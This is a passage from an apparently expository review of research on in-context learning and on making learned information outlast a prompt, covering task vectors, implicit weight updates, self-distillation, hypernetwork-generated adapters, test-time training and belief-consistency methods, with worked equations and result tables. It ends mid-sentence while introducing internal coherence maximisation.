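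Swaminathan and colleagues' model is easy to inspect because each state has a clear role, but this also makes it weak evidence about language models. Rebinding rewrites part of the model's stored table and uses tokens on both sides of a gap. A GPT-style model would have to do the equivalent in its activations, using only earlier tokens. They offer this as a hypothesis.

Unlike the autocatalytic account, rebinding predicts that new words in a familiar layout will be easy to learn from a prompt, while an unfamiliar layout will stay hard however many examples the prompt contains. Fang and Rajan's navigation networks fit the first half of this prediction, since they reused a stored grid layout with new observations. Rebinding also includes a simple form of repair, because a failed prediction changes only the entries responsible for it.

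### Recognising a world or learning a new one

*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between recognising a known environment and learning a new one. In environment recognition, a network has already learned a model of every environment during training and uses the context to identify the current one. In environment learning, it estimates from the context itself what tends to follow each situation and action. Only environment learning gives the network a world model that it did not have before.

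Wang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error of each method in an environment that the network has never seen. They measure error on a scale from 0, for a perfect match with the true probabilities, to 1. For recognition, the limit has the form

$$\text{error} \leq \min\left(\frac{c\,(|\mathcal{E}|-1)}{\sqrt{T}},\; M\right) + B$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of training environments, $T$ the length of the context, $M$ the largest difference between any two training environments, and $c$ collects the remaining factors. The last term, $B$, is the mismatch between the new environment and the closest model in the network's store. More context cannot reduce $B$, just as a perfect memory of Paris and Rome does not provide a map of Lisbon. For learning, the limit is

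$$\text{error} \leq \sqrt{\frac{2\,|O|\,|S|\,|A|\,\ln(4|O|/\delta)}{T}}$$

where $|O|$, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. It holds with probability $1-\delta$ once the context is long enough. This limit falls towards zero as the context grows, but it starts higher in complicated environments.

The formulas are useful for comparing the two methods but not for predicting how much context a network needs. In a five-by-five grid with four moves, a different observation at every place and $\delta=0.05$, the limit for learning applies only to contexts longer than about 360,000 steps, and at that length it is still 0.33. Fang and Rajan's networks had a map of such a grid after 250 steps. The theory assumes a learner that treats every transition as a separate fact, but those networks could rely on a layout they already knew.

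Wang and colleagues tested the distinction on simulated carts that balance a pole, varying gravity, the length of the pole and the masses of the cart and pole. A network trained on four versions predicted those four well but did much worse on others. One trained on 8,000 widely varying versions handled unfamiliar ones, but it became more accurate than the first network only after more than ten steps of context. Training on 8,000 versions from a narrow range helped about as much as training on 16 from a wide range.

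They then trained networks to predict the next camera image in mazes. Both training sets in the table contained 320 million images from long recordings. The scores measure image quality in decibels, so higher is better, and a gain of 3 means roughly half the squared error.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | 1 step of context | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Familiar | 18.54 | 23.32 | 26.00 |
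| 128 | New | 17.54 | 20.96 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 | Familiar | 16.80 | 23.11 | 25.05 |
| 32,000 | New | 16.37 | 23.17 | 24.65 |

The network trained on 128 mazes had the best final score in familiar mazes but improved little in new ones after 100 steps. The network trained on 32,000 mazes did almost equally well in both. Shuffling some of the observations in the context worsened its predictions more than the first network's, which suggests that the second network relied more on the context and less on its weights.

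These networks learned from camera images and used a simplified form of attention, so the results don't show how often language models learn a new environment rather than recognise one. The researchers also inferred the two methods from performance, without tracing them inside the networks. But the experiments suggest that in-context learning of new worlds depends on the variety of the training data. The autocatalytic account would need to explain why a network trained on 128 mazes is so much worse at organising observations from a new one.

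### An ability that fades during training

The network trained on four kinds of cart-pole adapted better earlier in its training. An early version predicted the familiar cart-poles less well than the later one, but the unfamiliar ones considerably better. The ability to learn in context can therefore fade as training continues, which is a different kind of transience from losing what was learned when a prompt ends.

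In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed this with images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled characters, followed by a ninth that the network had to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead.

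To find out which method the network used, the researchers tested it on sequences with two classes randomly relabelled as 0 and 1. Memorised labels don't help on this test, and guessing scores 50%. In runs of up to 50 million training steps, accuracy on the test rose and then declined, while the network's error on its training task kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. The decline is surprising because copying from the context already solved the training task.

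Making the network deeper did not reliably prevent the decline. More classes slowed it, as did a moderately uneven distribution, with a few common classes and many rare ones. Penalising large weights seemed to stop it altogether. Singh and colleagues present preliminary evidence that circuits for copying and for memorising compete within the network. Ordinary text has many rare words and names, which may help to preserve in-context learning in language models. The models that learned unfamiliar games in 2026 clearly still had the ability.

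When in-context learning fades during training, the change affects every later prompt. This is awkward for Vieira and Gabora's account of training, in which the density of catalysis rises until a large self-sustaining network appears. They would have to explain how the ability could then disappear while the model's predictions kept improving.

### Learning without changing a weight

A prompt can have an effect puzzlingly similar to training, even though the weights stay fixed. Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* that attention can produce the same prediction as a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

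Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$, and the task is to predict $y$ from $x$ with a rule of the form $y=\omega x$. Starting from $\omega_0$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

$$\omega_1 = \omega_0 + \eta\sum_i (y_i-\omega_0x_i)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The prediction for a new $x$ is then

$$\omega_1x = \omega_0x + \eta\sum_i (y_i-\omega_0x_i)\,(x_i\,x)$$

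The sum has the form of attention without softmax. The new $x$ is the query, each $x_i$ is a key, and the values are the errors $y_i-\omega_0x_i$. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $\omega_0=0$ and $\eta=0.2$, the new weight is $0.2\times(2+8)=2$, so the prediction for $x=3$ is 6. Attention gives the same prediction, $0.2\times(6+24)=6$, without computing or storing the new weight.

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this result and describes it as proof that a transformer can implement gradient descent. It also reports that earlier researchers found similar behaviour in simplified transformers trained on linear regression, the task of fitting straight-line rules like this one. The exact match depends on removing softmax and choosing suitable weights. Results from such tasks are weak evidence of how a language model learns to translate.

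The main result of Dherin and colleagues is more general. In a transformer layer, the attention step passes a vector to the feed-forward step, which first multiplies it by a matrix $W$. Let $A$ be the attention output at some token without the context, and $A+D$ the output with it. We want a change $\Delta W$ that makes the layer behave without the context as it would with it:

$$(W+\Delta W)A = W(A+D), \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta W\,A = WD$$

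One solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(WD)A^{T}}{\lVert A\rVert^2}$$

because $A^{T}A=\lVert A\rVert^2$, which cancels the denominator when $\Delta W$ multiplies $A$. The result is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which makes it a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. It is also the smallest change that works, as measured by the sum of its squared entries, and it has no effect on vectors at right angles to $A$. The formula requires only that $A$ is not zero. In a real transformer, where each step adds to the previous vector, the context also corresponds to a change in a second set of numbers, much like adding a steering vector.

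A small example shows how this works:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad D=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

With the context, the layer computes $W(A+D)=(4,1)$. Without the context but with the changed weights, it computes $(W+\Delta W)A$, which is also $(4,1)$. A second token has $A'=(0,2)$ and $D'=(1,0)$. The context should change $WA'$ by $(1,0)$, but $\Delta W\,A'$ is zero. The update made for the first token therefore has no effect on the second, and each token needs its own update.

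In general, no single set of altered weights replaces a prompt exactly. The computer also never applies these updates. Dherin and colleagues describe them as part of a different computation that gives the same output as the real one but is "never performed on the hardware". In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, they fitted one update to as many as 100 tokens at once, and it came close to reproducing the context's effect on other tokens too. Even this approximate update would change the stored weights only if someone applied it to them.

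The rank-one formula holds for every prompt and for untrained weights, so it can't explain why a trained model learns in context and an untrained one doesn't. The RAF label has the same weakness under Vieira and Gabora's definition. Calling the updates gradient descent adds little, because, as Dherin and colleagues point out, any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way. Their experiments are more informative. In transformers trained on linear regression, the implicit updates shrank steadily as the context grew and pointed in much the same direction as updates from actual training on the same examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the mathematics, again with updates of rank one, but leaves models trained on language to future work.

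If this account is right, the corrections should get smaller as examples accumulate, with no critical point at which a new structure appears. The parts also need not depend on one another, because each example can contribute its correction separately, as in the sum above.

### Task vectors that appear just in time

A single activation vector can provide most of the benefit of a prompt's examples. In a translation experiment, Hendel and colleagues inserted such a vector into a run that had no examples. Todd and colleagues independently found similar "function vectors", which combine the effects of several attention heads. If in-context learning forms a self-sustaining network that lasts for the whole prompt, one might expect its product to be available throughout the prompt.

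In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such vectors at different points in a prompt. They gave Gemma 3 models of three sizes example questions and answers, marked "Q:" and "A:", for tasks such as finding antonyms. They copied the activation vector from each of several formatting tokens into a run without examples to see whether it restored the model's ability to do the task. They also trained a linear probe to identify the task from the activations.

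The probe could identify the task almost anywhere in the prompt, but vectors that restored the ability appeared mainly at the colon just before an answer and hardly at all at most other formatting tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that the model has a lasting but inert representation of the task and assembles a usable one when needed. The usable vector became more effective with more examples, so it draws on the whole prompt.

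This fits better with a computation the model repeats before every answer than with a network that stays active between answers. Vieira and Gabora could reply that the network consists of the keys and values spread over the prompt, and that the vector is only its latest product. That is possible, but the network would then persist because of the stored text.

One vector isn't enough for every task. On two of the 14 simple tasks, both of which involved counting colours or fruit, a vector from a prompt with 32 examples recovered less than half the accuracy that the examples gave. When a prompt required several independent answers in a row, the vector's influence weakened from one answer to the next. More complicated tasks relied on representations spread across several tokens. The method shows which vector is enough to trigger a task, but not how the model inferred the task from the examples.

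### Tokens that gather into clusters

The mathematician Borjan Geshkovski and his co-authors study attention as a system of interacting particles, which is the most literal sense in which a transformer organises itself. Each token is a point on a sphere, and passing through the layers corresponds to the passage of time. In the simplest version, attention draws every token towards the others, and most strongly towards those that point in a similar direction. For two tokens separated by an angle $\theta$, this gives

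$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{2\sin\theta}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. With $\beta=10$, two tokens 6 degrees apart halve the angle between them in about 0.7 units of time. Two tokens at right angles need more than 1,000 units to do the same. Nearby tokens therefore gather quickly, while distant groups remain apart for a long time before they merge. Nobody specifies the groups in advance, and the tokens in a group hold one another in place.

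The equation leaves out the feed-forward steps and applies the same attention in every layer. It also lets the tokens attract each other, whereas with a causal mask the first token can attend only to itself, so it draws others towards it without moving. The small Llama model has only 32 layers, which may not be enough for slow effects to matter. Clustering is also not the same as learning, since if all the tokens eventually merged into one point, they would carry no information about the prompt. As in Yang and colleagues' account of the grid, repeated averaging can create visible order without any understanding of a task.

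Unlike the other accounts, clustering predicts a form of self-maintenance. If researchers push one token slightly away from its group in an early layer, the rest of the group should pull it back in later ones. Bigelow and colleagues found something similar in the experiments with stories. Later layers cancelled the effect of adding a probe's direction in a single layer, so they had to add it in seven layers at once to change the ratings. However, a steering vector they calculated from the difference between two sets of texts worked in one layer. They also did not trace the correction to attraction between tokens. Researchers could test whether the group restores a token by moving the token the same distance while blocking its attention to the rest of the group.

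## Making structure outlast the context

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is allergic to almonds, and a week later, in a new conversation, asks it for a birthday cake recipe. A good answer leaves out marzipan. The model therefore has to retain the allergy from the old conversation (persistence) and connect it with its knowledge from training that marzipan is made from almonds (integration). A method can achieve persistence without integration, or integration without persistence.

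By default the allergy is lost when the conversation ends. Engineers have several ways of preserving it:

| Where the fact goes | What lasts | What may be lost | What links it to marzipan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored keys and values | Everything the model computed from the conversation | Nothing, as long as the new text continues the old | Attention, when the model answers |
| A note or summary | A few sentences | Whatever the writer left out | The next forward pass, if the note is in the prompt |
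| The shared weights | Whatever training made more probable | Exact wording, and perhaps older knowledge | The training data, if they contain the link |
| An adapter (a small, separate set of extra weights) | A compressed trace of the text | Details | The altered forward pass |

### Keeping the text

Storing the keys and values is the most faithful option, but it takes up the most space. At two bytes per number, the small Llama model's store for a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 1.3 gigabytes. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), a small Gemma model needed more than 12 gigabytes of additional memory to answer a question about a text of 128,000 tokens. The store also works only when the model continues directly from the text that produced it, because each vector depends on everything before it. Loading it a week later resumes the old conversation but does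 not give the model a fact it could use in a different one.

A note such as "allergic to almonds" is short enough to fit into any prompt. In the best case, putting information in the prompt works very well. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) asked a Qwen model with seven billion weights about natural disasters that had happened after its training ended. With the relevant Wikipedia article in the prompt, the model got every detail right in 91% of its answers. It also answered all the indirect questions correctly, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

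That experiment always supplied the right article, but a real assistant has to find the right note. A request for a cake recipe doesn't mention allergies, so a search for related notes may miss the one that matters. Putting every note into the prompt avoids the search, but the material in a long prompt can interfere with itself. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, so for their largest datasets they gave the model only an eighth of the documents.

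Compression can therefore improve performance as well as save space. Charakorn and colleagues used a program that deletes the less informative words from a text. On some long documents, a Gemma model answered better from the shortened version than from as much of the original as would fit. On ARC-AGI-3, one difference between the two harnesses was whether they condensed old text or dropped it. But compressing a text requires deciding what matters before knowing the next question. If the allergy came up in a conversation about hotels, a summary of the travel plans might leave it out.

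Saving a note also doesn't connect it to other notes. A memory file can hold "allergic to almonds" and "favourite cake: Battenberg" for years, even though Battenberg is wrapped in marzipan, which contains almonds. A model can connect the two notes only when it reads them together.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

One way to try to make a fact part of what a model knows is to train the model on it. Lampinen and colleagues compared putting sets of invented facts in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on them, which means training it a little further on a small dataset. They mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash.

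One test, the reversal problem, asked the model which of four fictional celebrities matched a description. With all the facts in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although guessing would have scored 25%. The training data also included other celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those names because it had been trained to produce them.

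In a richer test, closer to ordinary knowledge, the researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the words with nonsense. If "gruds" stands for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded, a model that has read that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony should conclude that gruds are rony. Giving the model the facts in its prompt again worked better than fine-tuning it on them, both for reversals and for chains of inference like this one. But fine-tuning alone now beat chance on reversals, probably because other sentences supported the same conclusion. For example, a text that says both that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings gives a model more than one way to link eagles with birds. Both methods did poorly on categories about which the training data gave only a single fact.

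The most useful result came from combining the two. The researchers put the training data in a model's prompt, had the model write rephrasings, reversals and inferences that linked one document to others, and added this text to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set closed most of the gap and often did better than putting the data in the prompt. In the allergy example, this method would train the model on "she should not eat marzipan" as well as on the allergy itself.

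In this method, the model integrates information while it reads, and training only preserves the result. An inference that nobody wrote down may remain unavailable. This is a serious limit, because a single fact has a huge number of consequences and most of them never matter.

### Training on notes the model writes itself

The quality of the written inferences clearly matters, so Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write better ones. Their method, SEAL, gives the model a passage $C$ and has it write a "self-edit" $SE$, typically a list of implications. The program then fine-tunes the model on that list:

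$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, SE), \qquad SE \sim \text{LM}_\theta(\cdot \mid C)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the old weights and $\theta'$ for the new. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. For each of 50 passages, the researchers tried five self-edits and reinforced the one that led to the best answers. They did this twice and then tested the model on new passages.

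| Material for fine-tuning | One passage at a time | 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage itself achieved almost nothing. After SEAL training, a model with seven billion weights wrote notes that were about as useful as those of the much larger GPT-4.1, but it still got more than half the questions wrong. Zweiger and colleagues had chosen these passages because the same model could understand them in the prompt, so most of what it could do with the text was lost in the move into the weights.

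SEAL also depends on outside help, because rewarding a good self-edit requires questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in the context, but they did not test this. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, since every evaluation involves fine-tuning and testing a model.

### Imitating a model that has the text

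Context distillation uses a different source of guidance. The model plays two roles, a teacher with the text in its prompt and a student without it. Training changes the student's weights until it answers as the teacher does. For a text $c$ and a question $x$, Charakorn and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta_c}\; \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x,c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\theta_c$ is the student's weights and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the teacher, which has the note about almonds, suggests a fruit cake with a probability of 99% and a marzipan cake with 1%, while the student's figures are 70% and 30%. The divergence is

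$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.70} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.30} \approx 0.31$$

and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Training on a cake question thus teaches the student a consequence of the allergy, even if no sentence in the data spells it out. The lesson may stay confined to cakes, so researchers normally train on many different questions about the same text.

In the usual form of the method, the student learns from answers the teacher has written. Shenfeld and colleagues let the student write its own answers and had the teacher correct the probabilities at every token, so the student received guidance on the mistakes it actually made. They call this self-distillation fine-tuning. On the natural disasters of 2025, it gave the following results:

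| Method | Every detail correct | Correct, with no false statement | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the best evidence here that a fact can last and also connect with other knowledge. After self-distillation, the model used what it had learned about an earthquake to answer questions that did not mention the earthquake, nearly as well as it did with the article in its context. But the disasters were new events, so the model did not have to give up any older belief. Learning that a user has outgrown her allergy would be harder, because the model would have to replace what it had learned before.

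Self-distillation works only if the model can already make good use of the text in its prompt. A Qwen model with three billion weights learned less from self-distillation on chemistry questions than from ordinary fine-tuning. The seven-billion-weight model gained four points more from self-distillation than from fine-tuning, and the 14-billion-weight model gained seven points more. Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

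It also had the odd side effect that some students began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", although they had no text. They had learned the phrasing of a model that was reading a text, as well as the content. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly fixed this, but Shenfeld and colleagues consider that a makeshift solution.

### What new training erases

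Each weight helps store many things, so training on something new can damage something old. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL for it by giving a model a series of passages. They updated the weights after each passage and repeated the questions about all the earlier ones. Performance on the earlier passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated, but did not collapse. *STABLE* (2025) attributes the forgetting to the lack of any check on whether an edit does harm. It adds a program that evaluates each proposed edit and rejects it or scales it down if it would cause too much forgetting.

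Self-distillation reduces the problem because the teacher is the same model with a longer prompt, and it usually behaves much as it does without the addition. On a task in which the model had to call software tools, adding a worked example to the prompt raised accuracy from 42% to 100%. The example moved the model's probabilities about half as far from the original as ordinary fine-tuning did (a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26). Training a student to imitate this teacher is therefore less likely to change behaviour unrelated to the task.

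Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on three skills in turn: using tools, answering science questions and reasoning about medical cases. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill deteriorated as soon as training on the next began. With self-distillation, the model kept the earlier skills while it learned the later ones, although some of its general abilities declined slightly. Three skills are far fewer than an assistant would encounter in a year. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar advantage for programming problems. Its version balanced new learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on answers written by the teacher led to more forgetting.

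Standard tests of forgetting can also miss a subtler loss. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) studied models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. They gave the teacher the full solution to each training problem and then tested the student on competition mathematics. All five models got worse, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. The smallest model lost the most, falling from 37.2% to 30.8%, about a sixth of its score.

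The cause seems to be the teacher's certainty. Kaur and colleagues counted the points in the reasoning where several directions were open, meaning that no continuation had a probability above 25%. In one model, these points made up about 8% of all positions, but the share fell to about 3.5% when the teacher could see the whole solution. A teacher that can see the solution has no reason to write "wait" or "maybe" and start again, so the training discouraged such words. The student learned to hesitate less, even though it had not learned the solution.

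Two comparisons support this explanation. When a larger model without access to the solutions acted as the teacher, the smallest student improved from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same larger model could see the solutions, the student fell to 35.0%. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full working.

Shenfeld and colleagues had obtained a much better result with a reasoning model. Self-distillation raised OLMo 3's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 23.5%. Both studies can be right, because the medical test covered the subject of the training, whereas Kaur and colleagues tested difficult mathematics with room for almost 39,000 tokens of reasoning, where backtracking is especially valuable. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, their student models did as well as the original models or better. So a method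 can make new knowledge last while weakening the model's habits of checking it.

### Weights generated from a document

An adapter leaves the shared weights alone. The usual kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large matrix of weights:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$, the adapter contains only 65,536. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the shared weights lose no stored information.

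Charakorn and colleagues trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce such adapters. It converts the activations that a document causes in a language model into $A$ and $B$ in a single pass. It is trained so that the language model with the adapter matches the answers the same model gives with the document in its prompt. Dherin and colleagues derived prompt-specific weight updates, but these existed only in an equivalent description of the computation. The hypernetwork calculates approximate updates of this kind and applies them.

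On short reading-comprehension passages, the Gemma model with an adapter scored 82.5% as high as it did with the passage in its prompt. Producing the adapter took less than a second. Context distillation took about 40 seconds when the model was trained on the exact test question, and more than 100 seconds when it was trained on generated questions. For the 128,000-token text, the adapted model needed less than 50 megabytes of additional memory to answer, instead of 12 gigabytes. In another experiment, the hypernetwork received activations from a model that can process images and made an adapter for a model that can't. With this adapter, the text-only model sorted photographs into ten classes with 75% accuracy.

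A generated adapter may still give its contents too much weight. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that their hypernetwork may have learned to assume that every later question concerns the stored document, as every question did in training. An adapter for the almond allergy could then affect answers about train times.

Larger models can also use such adapters. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork for a version of DeepSeek with 284 billion weights. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of the tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The model sees the correct preceding text before each prediction, so the test measures memory for wording rather than the ability to reason with the document. The developers present the system as a basis for further work, not a finished product.

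Adapters are hard to combine. A user's allergy, her travel plans and her employer's handbook would each have a separate adapter, and a question may involve several of them. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to merge adapters from Doc-to-LoRA into one of the same size. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer. Using a separate adapter for each document scored 66.8. The best merged adapter scored 50.7 for two documents, 29.8 for five and 21.0 for ten. With adapters from a second hypernetwork, SHINE, the score fell more slowly, from 56.8 to about 50, 40 and 30 for the same numbers of documents.

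Adding the adapters together at full strength is even worse, for a reason that the geometry makes clear. Ordinary fine-tuning on different documents produces adapters that are nearly at right angles to one another, whereas those from SHINE point in much the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89. If $N$ adapters each have length 1 and an average similarity of $c$, the length of their sum is

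$$\sqrt{N + N(N-1)c}$$

For ten adapters at right angles to one another, this is about 3.2. For ten SHINE adapters it is about 9.5, because the part they share grows almost tenfold while the parts that distinguish the documents do not reinforce one another. Adding five or more SHINE adapters in this way gave a score of zero.

The better method merges the documents' representations inside the hypernetwork, before it turns them into weights. With a merger trained on questions about single documents, the model correctly answered 36% of the questions that require facts from two, the same as when the researchers simply averaged the representations. Accuracy rose to 42% only after they trained a merger to imitate a teacher model that had both documents in its prompt. As in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the link between two facts had to be part of the training. Yang and colleagues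 did not test documents that contradict each other.

A sensible compromise is to keep the text as the master copy. *vSFT* (2026) notes that people can store and edit information as ordinary language and generate an adapter only when they need it. If the user outgrows her allergy, she can delete one line, which is much easier than finding the allergy among billions of weights. In *vSFT*, the text is a supervisor's written comments. A hypernetwork turns them into changes to the weights of an agent (a language model that carries out a task over many steps) while the agent is working, but the supervisor still has to notice what went wrong.

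All of these are research systems. Shenfeld and colleagues describe deployed models as static, meaning that they can adapt through prompts and retrieved notes but do not change their weights in response to what they encounter. A chatbot that remembers a user's allergy from last week is therefore most likely reading a stored note.

### Memory that learns while it reads

Some networks change an internal memory as they read, without waiting for a separate round of training. Whereas a transformer's store of keys and values grows with the text, a recurrent model folds each new token or observation into a state of fixed size. In the simplest version, the state is a matrix $M$ that should return the value $v$ when given the key $k$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes it to

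$$M' = M - \eta\,(Mk - v)\,k^{T}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the memory already returns the right value, the error is zero and nothing changes. The network therefore writes down mainly what surprises it.

This rule can also overwrite what the network learned earlier in the same context, which is catastrophic forgetting on a small scale. Suppose $M$ is a row of two zeros and $\eta=1$. Storing the value 1 under the key $(1,0)$ gives $M=(1,0)$. The next fact has the value 0 and a similar key, $(0.6,0.8)$. The memory wrongly returns 0.6 for this key, so the rule changes $M$ to $(0.64,-0.48)$. The new key now correctly returns 0, but the first key returns 0.64 instead of 1. Keys at right angles would not have interfered, but a fixed-size state has room for only a limited number of them.

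Titans, an architecture from Google researchers, replaces the matrix with a small neural network whose old contents gradually fade. Nested learning, from some of the same researchers, generalises the idea to components that update at different speeds, so that fast components can adapt to the current text while slow ones change little.

Test-time training applies the principle to an existing language model by briefly fine-tuning it on the examples in a prompt. Zweiger and colleagues did this with a Llama model of one billion weights and puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The model chose how to vary the examples (by rotating or reflecting the grids, for instance) and how long to train on them. With the examples only in its prompt, it solved none of the eight test puzzles. When it trained on the examples before learning to choose good settings, 20% of attempts succeeded. After SEAL training, which taught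 it to choose better settings, 72.5% did. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would perform on ARC-AGI as a whole. A change to the weights also need not last. In test-time training, the program discards the change after one problem, whereas a note in a file would still be there the next day.

For world models of physical spaces, a fixed-size state makes very long contexts affordable. The maze network built by Wang and colleagues, which they call L2World, first compresses each camera image into a short code $s_t$. It then combines the code with the latest action $a_t$ and its previous memory $\phi_{t-1}$:

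$$(\phi_t,\,h_{t+1}) = f_\theta(\phi_{t-1},\,s_t,\,a_t)$$

The weights $\theta$ stay the same throughout. The network uses the output $h_{t+1}$ to predict the next code, which another part of the network converts back into an image. Wang and colleagues accepted less sharp images in exchange for a longer memory. Meta's V-JEPA models compress further, predicting only an abstract representation of a video without reconstructing the picture.

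L2World's predictions in new mazes kept improving over thousands of steps, but at each step the network received a real image that could correct its errors. An interactive video model that generates its own surroundings gets no such correction. If it draws a door in the wrong place, the mistaken image becomes part of the input for the next one, much as an error in a chatbot's answer becomes part of its context. So accurate predictions over 10,000 real images don't show that a generated world would stay consistent for a similar length of time.

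When the exploration ends, L2World's map is in $\phi$, not $\theta$. Software could save the state and reload it the next day, and the network would continue where it had stopped. If the network started in another maze with an empty state, it would have no information about the first maze. Combining two saved states would raise the same difficulty as merging two adapters.

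## Self-repair, self-driven activity and the theories that require them

A saved note can outlast a conversation even if it is wrong. If one note records an almond allergy and a later one records that the user enjoyed a slice of Battenberg, a cake covered in almond paste, the file holds both. A system capable of self-repair would detect the conflict and resolve it, and a self-driven one would do this without being asked.

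### Contradictions between answers

To detect a contradiction, a system has to recognise how two statements are related. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with 350 families of questions, each putting the same logical problem in several forms. GPT-5.4's answers were consistent 86% of the time in propositional logic and 84% of the time on conditional fallacies, but only 50% of the time with nested negations such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". Prompting the model to think step by step made little difference. Reasoning helped mainly with nested negations and conditional fallacies, and introduced a new failure with quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some").

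High accuracy therefore does not guarantee consistency. But a model that gets a double negative wrong may have misread the sentence, which is different from holding two conflicting beliefs. People also find negation hard, though it affects them much less. The questions came from templates and allowed only "yes", "no" and sometimes "cannot be determined", so they cover a small part of what a model might contradict itself about.

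Engineers can also mend contradictions from outside. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) sets out two of the rules that such methods enforce:

$$\neg(p \land \neg p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big((p \to q)\land p\big) \Rightarrow q$$

A system must not accept both a statement and its negation, and if it accepts $p$ and "if $p$, then $q$", it must also accept $q$. BeliefBank, a 2021 system by Kassner and colleagues, stores a model's answers and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for the set of answers that best satisfies such rules. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a poodle is a dog and 60% sure that a poodle is not an animal. These answers conflict with the rule that dogs are animals, so the solver changes the second, which the model is less sure of. BeliefBank then adds the corrected beliefs to the prompt for later questions, which improves consistency and accuracy.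 LoCo-LMs, a later method, instead rewards a model during training for answers that obey the rules.

In BeliefBank, the solver finds the conflict and the model contributes only its answers. This is repair of the model's beliefs, but not self-repair.

Models often don't repair a conflict between the prompt and their weights. In Park and colleagues' experiment, which rearranged the days of the week, the model learned to follow the new order but also kept the old one. Keeping both is useful if the new order belongs to a game or a story, but not if the prompt corrects a real mistake.

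### Labels that support one another

A more ambitious method makes coherence itself the training target. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which takes unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to school maths problems, and searches for "true" and "false" labels that fit together. ICM then trains the model on those labels, without any correct answers from people.

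The main part of the score is mutual predictability. For each claim $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the program shows the model all the other labelled claims and records how probable the model finds $y_i$:

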